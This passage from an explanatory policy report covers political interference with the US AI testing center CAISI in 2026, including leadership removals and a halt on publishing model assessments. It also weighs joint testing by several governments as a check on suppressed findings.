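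In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into his tenure. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. That could be a genuine conflict of interest, but some officials told the Journal that they thought the decision came from the administration's feud with the company. A written rule on former employees would help distinguish the two motives, because the administration would have to apply it to people from every company.

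Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says the administration gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. By November the center still had no permanent head.

Officials also restricted what CAISI could tell the public. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement page had disappeared. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials had ordered its removal while they completed the executive order. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies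 carried out the order, though CAISI continued testing internally. In August, members of Congress asked about the halt, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

Security concerns could justify withholding a particular assessment, but a halt on publishing any of them is harder to justify. CAISI could have published its methods and general conclusions and left out the dangerous details, as outside evaluators do. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes its crash-test results, which lets buyers compare cars and researchers question the tests.

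CAISI's work also had little influence when the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for nearly three weeks in June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but that senior officials and business leaders competing for the president's attention largely determined the outcome. The government can evidently put great pressure on a developer even though its testing programme is voluntary, and in this case it did so without publishing a technical assessment that outsiders could check.

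In November, two former officials told Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring more prominence and money. The British institute has gained influence partly through its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, a role that may make it harder to publish results that embarrass the government. The British institute's influence and the American center's silence both depend on the goodwill of ministers and officials, so a change of government could reverse either.

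The White House has also not explained how government tests fit with the outside audits promised in its voluntary Accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing still has if companies set up internal evaluations and hire outsiders. One possible role is checking those auditors' work, but the center would need access to their files and the freedom to report what it found.

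### Testing by several governments

If several governments test the same model, no single one can hide the result. Suppose three institutes each have a 30% chance of being politically pressured into suppressing a bad finding about Orrin. If the pressures are independent, the chance that all three suppress it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But all three need Calder's permission to test the model, so Calder can stop them all by refusing access.

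Joint testing has worked on a small scale. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release and published their findings. That November, members of a new international network of institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, mainly to develop common methods. It covered general knowledge, false answers and performance in several languages. In 2025, members tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. They found that the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that AI graders also varied in reliability.

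An institute working alone might have missed the weaknesses in languages its staff don't speak. However, the network didn't need developers' permission for the 2024 pilot and the language tests, because it used models with public weights. These exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether governments can jointly examine an unreleased model when its developer is reluctant. The enclave that Singapore's institute used to test Gemini could help with the practical side, since several governments could run their own secret questions on one copy of a model without showing them to the developer or each other.

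In 2026, nearly 30 countries backed the joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. Most have no frontier developer of their own and little power to demand access individually. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic weight to persuade the largest AI companies to follow such guidelines. For example, they could agree to buy AI services only from developers that admit a jointly chosen evaluator and let it publish its conclusions. A developer would find this condition harder to refuse from 30 governments than from one small customer.

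O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thinks an international system will be very hard to create until the United States has its own. Frontier developers are mostly American, and the US government could object to foreign governments inspecting models it considers important to national security. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to models sold in Europe, so the EU does not need to wait for an American law. Other institutes lack this right, but they could benefit from it if the office shared its methods and general conclusions, although confidentiality rules would limit what it could pass on.
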